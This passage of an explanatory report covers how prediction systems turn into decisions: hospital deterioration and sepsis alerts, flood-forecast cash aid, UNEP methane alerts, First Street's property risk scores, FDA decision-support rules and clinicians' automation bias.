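and if pₜ = C/L, then C/(L − C) equals pₜ/(1 − pₜ). Clinicians therefore need not put a price on illness. They only have to decide how many needless interventions they would accept for each useful one. Accepting nine means a threshold of 10%.

The farm map from earlier flagged 90 of 10,000 plots correctly and 495 wrongly. For an inspector who accepts nine wasted visits per discovery, its net benefit is 0.0090 − 0.0495/9 = 0.0035, equivalent to 35 discoveries with no wasted visits. For an inspector who accepts only four, it is 0.0090 − 0.0495/4 = −0.0034, which is worse than visiting no plots. These inspectors need at least 10% and 20% of their visits to lead to a discovery, and the map's net benefit is zero when this threshold equals its precision, about 15%. Alerts are better than doing nothing only if their precision exceeds the user's threshold, and to be useful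 they must also be better than acting on every case.

Net benefit, like the cost-loss rule, is based on the assumption that acting on a correct alert helps. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that hospitals should therefore judge sepsis alerts by whether they change care safely, for example through faster antibiotics at an acceptable alert burden, rather than by a higher AUC.

### Alert load and fatigue

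Alert load is the number of alerts a person must handle in a given time. On average, staff must check 1/precision alerts to find one real case. In a review that *MultiCardioNet* cites, this number was 4.9 for statistical models of patient deterioration and 7.1 for older scores that add up points for abnormal signs.

Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts after many false ones. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chaired the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that some sepsis alerts were wrong so often that clinicians turned them off "without even acknowledging" them.

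Alert fatigue can make a more sensitive setting less useful. Suppose a ward gets 20 alerts a day, 8 of them real, and staff answer 90%. They reach about 7 real cases. If the hospital lowers the threshold, the ward gets 60 alerts, 12 of them real. If staff now answer only half, they reach 6 real cases, even though sensitivity has risen by half.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts nurses receive without changing the model. At Duke University's health system, a model that predicts patient deterioration produced 3,966 notifications for 1,437 hospital stays, or 8.7 a day for a single charge nurse, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. On the nurses' advice, the team lengthened the pause before a repeat notification from four hours to six. RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, adjusted an oversensitive alert and then sent it to the rapid response team instead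 of the bedside nurse (Becker's Hospital Review). Rapid response teams treat patients who deteriorate outside intensive care.

### Cash before a flood

Aid agencies usually pay out after a disaster. In forecast-triggered aid, also called anticipatory action, they agree on a plan, a budget and a forecast threshold beforehand, and release the money when a forecast crosses that threshold.

In July 2020, a United Nations scheme in Bangladesh used two flood forecasts to time cash payments. Agencies went on standby when the first forecast showed a more than 50% chance of severe flooding on the Jamuna river about ten days ahead. A second forecast, about five days ahead, triggered the release of the money. The World Food Programme sent 4,500 taka (about $53) by mobile phone to 23,434 households. *Anticipatory cash transfers in climate disaster response* (Pople et al., 2021) compared recipients with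 similar households that the programme had not reached. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms.

The cash was not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not see. The comparison also combines the effect of the money with the effect of its timing. A poor household benefits from $53 in any month, so the forecast adds only the benefit of receiving it before the flood rather than after. The International Rescue Committee compared early and late payments in north-east Nigeria, and Bedru Balana and colleagues reported in 2023 that households paid early took more steps to protect themselves.

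The cost-loss rule does not determine how likely a flood must be before a fund pays out cash aid. A false alarm wastes less than the amount paid, because a poor household still has the cash, which favours a threshold below 50%. But a fund that can pay only once a season may have nothing left for a real flood after a false alarm, which favours a higher threshold.

### What happens after a methane alert

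UNEP's methane alert system, MARS, has produced far more alerts than repairs. In October 2025, after about 3,500 alerts, S&P Global reported 25 cases of mitigation in ten countries. In June 2026, UNEP (2026) reported more than 5,000 alerts, a 13% response rate (up from 12%) and over 40 verified mitigations. By November the total had reached 46 mitigated sources in 13 countries, according to Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions continues to accelerate* (2026). The five newest accounted for 125,000 tonnes of methane.

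Alerts rose by over 40% in eight months, while the response rate barely changed. The count of repairs also exaggerates recent progress. It rose from 25 in October 2025 to the 41 that Baker reported in 2026, but only six of those 41 sources stopped emitting in 2026, so at least ten of the 16 additions must have stopped before 2026.

Under UNEP's procedures, an alert counts as answered when the government's contact person, or focal point, sends back information about the event, even if the source has not been fixed. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1,500 notified oil and gas sources. Operators or governments had given feedback on about 170 of them (11%) and had effectively fixed nearly 25 (under 2%).

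The feedback suggests that most detected plumes came from permitted, short-lived events such as planned venting or emergency releases. In other cases, repairs were temporary or needed months or years of work. MARS can therefore detect a plume correctly when there is no leak to repair, so its precision is higher for plumes than for repairable leaks. However, this evidence comes from the minority who replied, and operators have a reason to describe leaks as permitted.

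Whether an alert gets a response also depends on administration. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* reports that nearly a third of sources get a response in countries with a focal point, a designated contact for the alerts. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and Yemen respond to almost all of theirs. The rate is 2% in the 14 notified countries without a focal point, where UNEP sends the alert to the country's permanent representative and hopes it reaches someone who can contact the operator. Some of the gap probably reflects willingness, since governments that want to act are more likely to appoint a focal point.

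The guidance proposes deadlines of 30, 60 or 90 days, depending on the size of the leak and how often it recurs, and recommends giving officials legal power to make operators respond. The United States may be moving away from such requirements. In October 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would propose rescinding its Super Emitter Program, a rule about large methane leaks, according to Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever*. Earthworks, a campaign group, cites a UNEP figure of 2% for the American response rate to MARS alerts.

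UNEP checks later satellite images to see whether a source has stopped, which is better evidence than an operator's word. But it has no comparison group, so the 46 may include leaks that operators would have fixed without an alert. Still, alerts cost little and the leaks are large, so the system could be worth its cost even if operators repair few of them.

### Trials of hospital alerts

Randomised trials can show whether an alert changes what happens to patients. Early trials found that accurate alerts could fail to improve outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of patients with alerts died, against 1.2% of those without, so the alerts identified patients at higher risk, but notifying a nurse did not reduce deaths or transfers to intensive care. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, alerts for some of the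 571 patients went directly to the rapid response team, and alerts for the rest were hidden. In the first group, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the second, although a trial of that size could miss a difference of several percentage points.

The most favourable large trial tested CONCERN, a model that scans nurses' records for signs of worry, such as extra notes and measurements. In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals either to show the model's score or not to show it. In the units that showed it, every nurse and prescriber on a patient's team saw a green, yellow or red icon that updated hourly and did not interrupt their work. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

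The risk of death was 35.6% lower in the units with the score. Mortality was 0.55% in those units, compared with 0.95% in units without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients (NEJM Journal Watch). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%, which may mean staff were spotting trouble sooner.

According to the preprint, the survival analysis stopped following each patient at the first bad event, so the 181 and 265 deaths it compares include only patients for whom death was that first event. A patient who was transferred to intensive care and died there would not be counted. If the score led to those extra transfers, it could have lowered the count by more than the number of deaths it prevented.

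Other randomised trials have tested alerts tied to a particular response:

- In one emergency department, a sepsis flag with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews this trial of 598 patients.
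- A Thai trial in the same review raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median wait fell by only four minutes.
- *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* found that high-risk patients received more intensive care when doctors got the alert, and that 0.2% died of heart causes against 2.4%. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio was wide, from 0.01 to 0.56.

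Studies without randomisation also tend to report benefits, but some of their designs bias the results in favour of the alert. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* followed 2,906 alerts in Korea. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of the patients within 24 hours, and 1.06% of these had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the others. A patient whose heart stopped before anyone came could be counted in the second group, which would make responding look more protective than it was. Doctors may also have not responded to alerts for patients they thought they could not help.

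The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals introduced an alert based on Epic's deterioration score (a different model from its sepsis score). Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index* reports an 18% reduction in the odds of death after adjustment for risk. The unadjusted rates give a reduction of about 24%, so a change in the mix of patients explains part of the fall. Other improvements in care over the same period may explain more of it.

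Another Korean study introduced an alert one hospital at a time. Among patients with sepsis, mortality was 6.66% with the alert and 9.82% without. But according to *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, treatment did not start significantly sooner, so it is unclear how the alert would have saved lives. A randomised trial of an alert that does not require staff to change their routines finished recruiting at four Korean hospitals in March 2026. The researchers expect to submit its first results in 2027 (*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*).

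The choice of outcome can reverse the conclusion about whether a prediction tool helps. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) combined rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests into one outcome, and treated a 10.4-point fall as a success. By that standard, CONCERN's extra transfers would count against it, even though a transfer may mean either that staff acted in time or that they acted too late.

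### From a better model to a better decision

A more accurate model improves a decision only if it changes somebody's choice. Better forecasts for the river above would be worth nothing to the user with cheap protection unless they sometimes put the risk below 2%. The alert also has to reach a person who has the authority and time to respond and a remedy that still works.

The benefit of a prediction depends on the share of cases it detects, multiplied by how often people respond in time and how often the response works. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate. A model flags 80, staff reach half of those in time, and treatment saves a quarter of the patients they reach, or 10 people. A better model that flags 90 would save about 11. Keeping the old model but reaching three-quarters of flagged patients in time would save 15. Similarly, if UNEP's methane system found twice as many leaks but the response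 rate stayed at 13%, most of the new alerts would still go unanswered.

A simple alert can work if staff respond to it. In the SCREEN trial, which Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2025, hospitals in Saudi Arabia introduced a sepsis alert based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, without machine learning. The risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell by about 15%.

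Hospitals can also run out of capacity after staff respond to a prediction. CONCERN led staff to transfer more patients to intensive care, and Liu, a clinician reviewing the trial, advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. When a unit is full, admitting one patient means moving another out or making someone wait.

When an agency can't investigate every alert, ranking alerts more accurately can help it find more real cases, while detecting more cases may not. Suppose an agency can investigate 50 alerts a month and receives 200, of which 30% are real. If it picks at random, it finds 15 real cases on average. A more sensitive model that sends 300 alerts with the same precision would not change that number. If a model ranked the alerts so that 60% of the top 50 were real, the agency would find 30. Doubling the number of investigators while keeping the old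 model would also raise the average to 30.

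## Property risk scores that cannot yet be checked against outcomes

Buyers, lenders and insurers use scores that estimate a house's flood risk over the next 30 years. A hospital can usually find out within weeks whether a patient it flagged had sepsis, but a buyer has no comparable way to check a flood score. Even after 30 years, there will be only one outcome for that house.

The best-known supplier is First Street, a New York company that scores US properties from 1 to 10 for flood, fire, wind, heat and air quality. It supplies data to more than 30 federal agencies, according to *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026). In *Physical risk now drives credit decisions*, the financial data company MSCI, which bought First Street in 2026, promotes the data as an input to banks' calculations of expected loan losses and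 capital requirements.

### From a storm to a score

A flood modeller first estimates how often rain, rivers and storm surges reach a given severity. A hydraulic model then simulates how the water spreads over the terrain and calculates its depth at each house. A damage function converts that depth into damage as a share of the building's value. The modeller repeats the calculation for future years under a climate scenario.

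Suppose a model estimates that a $300,000 house has a 1% chance each year of flooding to half a metre above its floor, and the damage function puts the loss from such a flood at 25% of the house's value. One flood would cost $75,000, so the average annual loss is $750. If the terrain map shows the house half a metre too low, the water would only reach floor level, and the true average annual loss would be close to zero.

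The chance of at least one flood in 30 years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₃₀),

where p₁ is the chance in the first year, p₂ in the second, and so on. A constant 1% gives 26%. If the climate scenario raises the yearly chance steadily from 1% to 2%, the result is about 36%.

First Street's *Flood Model Methodology* describes its flood score as a measure of cumulative risk over a 30-year mortgage. The First Street Foundation published an early version of the underlying data, which gives flood depths for storms expected once every 2, 5, 20, 100 and 500 years. The data cover 2021, 2036 and 2051, with low, medium and high cases of a single climate scenario.

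First Street's models mainly simulate physical processes. Machine learning can fill in missing building details or replace a slow simulation, and some wildfire vendors train models directly on past fires and insurance claims.

Insurers also run image-recognition models on photographs from aircraft, drones and satellites. The models estimate the condition of a roof or the distance from a house to the nearest trees, and insurers use the results to set prices, demand repairs or refuse renewal. An inspector can check these estimates now by visiting the property, but it takes years of claims to establish whether a worn roof doubles the risk of a claim.

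False alarms matter here, as they did with the farm map. Suppose 5% of 100,000 roofs are in bad condition, and a model flags 90% of the bad roofs and 5% of the sound ones. It would flag 4,500 bad roofs and 4,750 sound ones. An insurer that refused to renew policies for all the flagged roofs without inspecting them would be wrong about more than half of those roofs. The model may also flag a roof that the owner has replaced since the photograph was taken.

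### How much the vendors disagree

Dusseau and colleagues at the Woodwell Climate Research Center compared seven flood models. The table shows the average annual loss in Florida per $1,000 of insurance coverage, as estimated by five of the models.

| Model | Expected annual loss per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Karen Clark & Company | $0.17 |
| Florida Public Flood Loss Model | $1.81 |
| Aon | $2.20 |
| Verisk | $2.26 |
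| KatRisk | $2.75 |

The modellers used different sets of properties, which could explain part of the spread but hardly a thirteenfold gap between the first model and Verisk's. Dusseau and colleagues point to Karen Clark's damage function, which caps inland damage at 56.8% of a building's value in 15 feet of water, while Aon's reaches 73.7%. Karen Clark's figure is less than a quarter below Aon's, so other causes must matter too. One may be Karen Clark's simpler method for storm surge, which fills low ground like a bathtub instead of simulating the flow.

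Models with similar state totals can still differ on where the losses will fall. Aon's and the public model's Florida totals are close, but the r² between their ZIP-code estimates was only 0.47, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one model's estimates accounts for 47% of the variation in the other's. The r² between Aon's and Karen Clark's estimates was 0.10.

Models agree even less about single properties. A 2024 study by Jochen Schubert and colleagues compared First Street's flood estimates for Los Angeles with those of an academic model, and the two agreed on which properties were at risk about one time in four. A Bloomberg comparison that year found 21% agreement, according to Carrier Management (2025). Both comparisons apparently used the same academic model, so they are not independent evidence.

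A 25% overlap between two models' lists of flagged houses is less extreme than it sounds. If each model flags 1,000 houses and 400 are on both lists, the models flag 1,600 different houses between them, and the shared 400 are 25% of that total. They are also 40% of each list, and the models agree on all the houses that neither flags. Still, a buyer whose house is on one list has only a 40% chance of finding it on the other, and comparing the lists cannot show which is right.

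CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, asked nine companies for a small sample of scores in 2024. It found that scores from two that supplied data, XDI and Jupiter Intelligence, broadly agreed at state level but differed systematically at individual addresses. First Street told the group that its data were online, but the terms of service there appeared to prohibit such use. In a study that Carrier Management describes, one vendor's model made a more basic error, placing a well-known Boston store on a similarly named road in Atlanta.

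### What a backtest can show

A backtest compares a model's output with events that have already happened. Dusseau and colleagues ran one on claims from 1978 to 2024 under the National Flood Insurance Program, the federal scheme that provides most US home flood cover. They adjusted old claims for inflation and for growth in the number of insured homes. The adjusted losses averaged $1.74 a year per $1,000 of coverage. The three models that the programme uses in its pricing gave an average of $1.80, less than 4% higher.

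That close match depends on two choices. First, the researchers counted modelled losses only up to the size expected once in 150 years, because the claims record contains nothing rarer. Without that cap, the models' average rises to $2.63. Second, they used the full 47-year claims record. Claims since 2000 alone average $2.37, well above the full record, partly because of Hurricane Katrina, so even 47 years of national data leave the true average uncertain.

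First Street's expected loss rate inside the government's high-risk flood zones was 1.5 times the average of the pricing models, although it was higher in only 17 of the 48 mainland states. First Street also expected 1.09% of properties to flood in an average year, compared with a claim rate of 0.79%. Insured homes are more exposed than the typical property, so the claim rate should have been higher. These estimates come from First Street reports of 2020 and 2021. Dusseau and colleagues believe its newer estimates are also too high, but they could not test the current model directly.

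Predicting the right number of floods across a district does not validate the scores of individual houses. If half the houses have a 0.1% yearly chance of flooding and the other half 1.9%, a model that gives every house 1% will predict the right total but overstate the risk for the first half and understate it for the second.

First Street has also recreated 55 river and coastal floods that occurred since 2001 and, where it could, checked the results against flood reports and federal claims, according to its *Historic Flood Methodology*. This tests whether the model puts water in the right place for a storm that has already happened, but provides little evidence of how often such storms will come.

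The company's most prominent result concerns the Eaton Fire, one of the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. KION reports that the company's chief executive, Matthew Eby, said its maps had given a high-risk rating to more than 90% of the homes that burned and had outperformed California's official maps. The 90% figure is the maps' sensitivity, the share of burned homes they rated high-risk. Maps that gave this rating to a random 90% of all homes in the area would also include about 90% of the burned ones. Assessing the maps therefore also requires the share of surviving homes that they rated high-risk.

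A single fire or hurricane, such as Isaias, does not test a stated probability. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Zillow Chickened Out* points out that First Street's models are too new to have produced much evidence of their calibration. A more direct test of house-level scores would record them before a disaster, then compare the scores of damaged houses with those of undamaged neighbours. Vendors would have to keep dated copies of old scores, and insurers would have to share claims by address.

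### Zillow and the listing service

Zillow, the largest US home-listing site, announced in 2024 that it would show First Street's scores. It removed them on 14 November 2025 and now links to First Street's website instead. The removal affected more than a million listings, according to The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025). It followed complaints from the California Regional Multiple Listing Service (CRMLS), which runs a database that estate agents use to share listings. Zillow said it was complying with "varying MLS requirements", while CRMLS said it had not changed its rules.

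In Inman's *Zillow reverses course and removes climate data from listings* (2025), Art Carter, who heads CRMLS, objected to predictions that gave whole neighbourhoods a 50% chance of flooding that year and a 99% chance within five years. He said these places had not flooded for 40 or 50 years, and that most of the predictions had been in place for almost five years.

Whether a flood-free history counts against a property's risk score depends on the flood probability the score assigns. The table shows this for a risk that stays constant from year to year.

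| Yearly chance of a flood | Chance of at least one in 30 years | Chance of none in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 67% |
| 4% | 71% | 20% |
| 10% | 96% | 1.5% |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Less than one in a trillion |

An owner's report that a property has never flooded is very strong evidence against a 50% score but almost none against a 1% score. Climate change can make the past a poor guide, but it would have to have raised the risk enormously to explain a 50% score for such a property. Carter's cases are strong evidence that some of First Street's extreme probabilities were wrong, though not that its moderate ones are. This holds even though the cases may be the worst that CRMLS found among many listings, and shallow flooding can go unrecorded.

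CRMLS also asked Realtor.com, Redfin and Homes.com to remove the probabilities and flood maps but did not object to the 1-to-10 scores, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025). That would leave buyers with the scores, which are harder to test. Carter could challenge "99% within five years" because it was specific enough to be proven wrong, unlike a score of 9 out of 10.

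First Street has good reason to find more houses at risk than government flood maps do, including some far from any river, because those maps largely omit flooding from intense rain. Eby said in Online Marketplaces' *Zillow Removes "Suspicious" Climate Data From Listings* that banks, insurers, engineering firms and federal agencies had validated the models, and that the full methods were public. Dusseau and colleagues think the company's loss estimates are too high but still call it a leader in disclosing its methods. Sellers and agents gain from hiding a real risk, and the buyer bears the loss if the damage occurs.

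Real estate agents complained that the scores reduced their sales, but Zillow's sales data do not measure the scores' effect. Of the homes listed in June 2024, 52% of those with high flood risk had sold by the following March, compared with 71% of those with low risk. However, riskier homes also cost more to insure, and Zillow had not yet announced the scores when owners listed these homes. If a score does lower the price of a house, the discount compensates the buyer for a real risk when the score is right, but is an unjustified loss to the seller when it is wrong.

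Redfin kept the scores but lets sellers ask it to remove one they think is inaccurate. This helps sellers with wrong scores, but it skews what buyers see because sellers have little reason to challenge a score that is wrongly low. Realtor.com's *Climate Risk Isn't Stopping Home Buyers* (2026) found that shoppers in some of the most expensive markets still considered high-risk homes over safer ones nearby.

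### Nebraska and Florida go to court

Nebraska sued First Street in August 2026 under its consumer protection laws. The Attorney General's *Complaint* alleges that the company sold uncertain estimates as "transparent, unbiased, and peer-reviewed" without telling buyers about their limitations. It accepts that all models make errors and does not demand perfect accuracy.

The peer-review allegation is the easiest to check. While launching a wind model in February 2023, Eby said that First Street put everything through peer review, but the paper on that model did not appear in a journal until August. On its help pages, the company says more narrowly that its flood and wildfire methods build on peer-reviewed research. Peer reviewers can approve a method even if no one has checked its score for a particular house.

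Nebraska also objects to how First Street handles disputes. The company generally does not change a score because an owner challenges it. Owners who pay for a report can enter details of their house for a better estimate, but the public score stays the same. The complaint describes a house in Asheville, North Carolina, with a flood score of 10 that stayed dry through Hurricane Helene in 2024. After local press coverage, First Street wrote that the house lay in an "area of known limitation" and removed the rating. A New Hampshire owner's score fell from 9 to 7 after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about a report that showed the wrong address.

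First Street has a reason to resist individual appeals. Owners rarely contest a score that is too low, so a company that corrected only the scores people complained about would gradually understate risk. That does not justify withholding known limitations or leaving a wrong address uncorrected. The company could let owners correct facts, such as floor height, without negotiating over probabilities.

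Other parts of Nebraska's case are weaker. Nebraska treats federal flood maps as the industry standard and First Street's departure from them as a sign of error, but the maps and First Street's model cover different kinds of flooding. Nebraska also contrasts the thousands of homes in the state that First Street considers at risk with the state's roughly 9,100 federal flood policies, but many people at risk have no flood insurance.

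Florida filed a similar suit on 23 October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Florida AG sues climate analytics provider First Street over home risk scores* that the suit alleges the scores made homes sell more slowly and for less. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, shares some of the concerns about First Street's marketing but fears that such suits could discourage companies from publishing risk data. She said in Claims Journal's *Florida Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* (2026) that scientific models "can disagree without being willfully deceptive". Whether anyone owes compensation for a wrong score is a separate question.

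### Public review before use

Banks already examine models more closely than home buyers can. Slides from the First Street Foundation, the non-profit that first developed the scores, quote a private bank that had to document any outside model in enough detail for someone to reproduce it. States can do something similar for the public.

Florida's Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, set up in 1995, reviews the models that insurers in the state use to set premiums. Dusseau and colleagues describe Florida as the only US government that regulates flood catastrophe models. A modeller submits a public document with its methods and results. Specialists in meteorology, engineering, statistics, insurance mathematics and computing then visit the modeller's offices to inspect unpublished code and data. They compare simulated storms and losses with real ones and vary the inputs to see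 which affect the results most. They also check that the results make sense, for example that a stronger building does not have higher expected losses than a weaker one in the same place.

State law exempts the modellers' trade secrets from public disclosure, and the commission discusses them in closed sessions, so outsiders have to trust the reviewers on those points. But the public documents are detailed enough for independent comparison, and they supplied the figures for three of the five models in the table above. Florida also funds a public model, which gives reviewers a benchmark that no vendor owns.

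The commission's review has not brought hurricane wind models into agreement. A 2017 study by Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. compared five models submitted to the commission. For a loss expected once in 100 years, the models' 95% ranges ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. Reviewers can reject faulty code or an implausible damage function, but they don't have the centuries of storm data needed to show which model is right.

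Florida's review does not cover scores on property listings either. None of the three flood submissions that Dusseau and colleagues found came from First Street. The state examines a model before an insurer may use it to set a premium, but the state challenged First Street's scores only after buyers had been seeing them for years.

Until the end of 2024, home insurers in California had to base the catastrophe part of their rates on at least 20 years of past losses. New rules let them use wildfire models that the state's insurance department has reviewed. Consumer representatives can take part in the review, but they must sign confidentiality agreements to see protected material. Some consumer groups object that the public still cannot inspect the models.

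The California rules require models to account for fire precautions, which can change the result considerably. A California Department of Insurance (2026) briefing presents estimates modelled by Moody's for the Eaton Fire area. Rebuilding the whole community to a fire-resistant standard would reduce average annual losses by an estimated 31% compared with the earlier construction, or by 35% under a stricter version of the standard. These estimates have not yet been checked against losses from an actual fire.

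Since 2022, California has required insurers to tell owners their wildfire score and let them appeal it. An owner who has cleared brush or replaced a wooden roof can prove it with a photograph and have the insurer reconsider the score before any fire occurs.

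## Whether human review catches the errors

Florida's reviewers examine a catastrophe model before an insurer may use it. One argument against such checks is that they are unnecessary when a person makes the final decision, because that person will notice a wrong recommendation and reject it. The argument has four premises:

1. The reviewer can see the basis of the recommendation.
2. The reviewer has the time and skill to judge it.
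3. The reviewer has information that the platform lacks.
4. The reviewer departs from the recommendation when it is wrong and follows it when it is right.

The best-studied reason a reviewer may miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt.

### How US law uses the argument

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on the exemption, explains four criteria. Software must meet all of them:

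1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

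The independent-review criterion makes the human-review argument part of the law, so the FDA does not have to check software first if doctors can check its reasoning themselves. But the software must also meet the other criteria. Software that reads X-rays remains a device even if a radiologist reviews every result. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is also a device, because the stream counts as a pattern, while a single blood glucose result counts as medical information.

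One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines. It names the guidelines, shows how the patient fits them and flags missing data, so a doctor can check each step. The FDA also describes a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. This tool fails the independent-review criterion, even though the doctor has plenty of time, because its developer does not adequately disclose which information it uses or which variables influenced the result.

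The legal test concerns what the software is intended to enable, not what doctors do with it. The FDA says developers may need usability testing, but it does not generally ask for evidence that doctors reject wrong recommendations.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with a small correction on 29 January. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics had argued that the 2022 guidance imposed conditions not in the statute.

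The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 guidance required more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by another law firm, Cooley. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that offers only one option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The FDA has also relaxed its position on risk scores and now accepts some that estimate a patient's future risk of heart disease.

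Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives a single recommendation fails the criterion on recommendations, although Cooley describes it as falling outside the device definition. The FDA has only chosen not to enforce the rules for this software, and it could reverse that choice without new legislation.

The condition is also hard to apply, because the doctor may still need to find out whether only one option is appropriate. If the program recommends one antibiotic when another would have been better, it did not meet the condition, but no one will know that without checking the recommendation.

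Urgent decisions remain outside the exemption because the FDA considers a professional unlikely to have time for an independent review. A score for future heart disease can escape enforcement, but not if it covers the next 24 hours. The correction of 29 January deleted references to time-critical decisions on two pages. As a result, urgency is now mainly a reason for software to fail the independent-review criterion, although several examples still cite the criterion on recommendations too. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device under either reading.

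The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias to the independent-review criterion. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a professional follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a professional fails to act because no prompt appeared. Cooley objects that doctors routinely make urgent decisions and that the FDA cites only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, to support its concern. That paper alone is weak support, but later experiments with clinicians support the concern.

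### Seeing the basis of a recommendation

A doctor who knows that 20% of a model's alerts are correct still does not know whether the current alert is one of them. Developers therefore often add an explanation of each result, such as a highlighted area on an X-ray.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from an ordinary model and from models they had deliberately biased.

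| AI advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model, with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanation | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from biased advice only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

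Language models can supply links to published sources, which are easier to check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

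The citations were useful evidence of whether CORA was right. It was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated them found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. But when doctors had the right answer and CORA had a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they found no supporting source, and in only 8 of 23 where they thought they had found one.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting sources at random. Doctors already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read its sources more generously. Either way, these doctors had the kind of material the independent-review criterion calls for, and some abandoned a correct answer after reading it.

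### Time and skill

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

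| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. However, the table compares wrong suggestions only with right ones and has no figures for radiologists working unaided. Some of them would have misjudged these mammograms without any suggestion, and right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. The same caution applies to *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, in which clinicians were right 62.5% of the time with correct suggestions and 40.0% with wrong ones.

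*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* measures the effect of feedback more cleanly, because participants interpreted each X-ray before they saw the AI's verdict and heatmap. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. Answering first may have made participants less likely to be misled by wrong feedback, although the two studies also differ in images, tasks and participants.

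Clinicians also accept wrong results in real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms on which a computer had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

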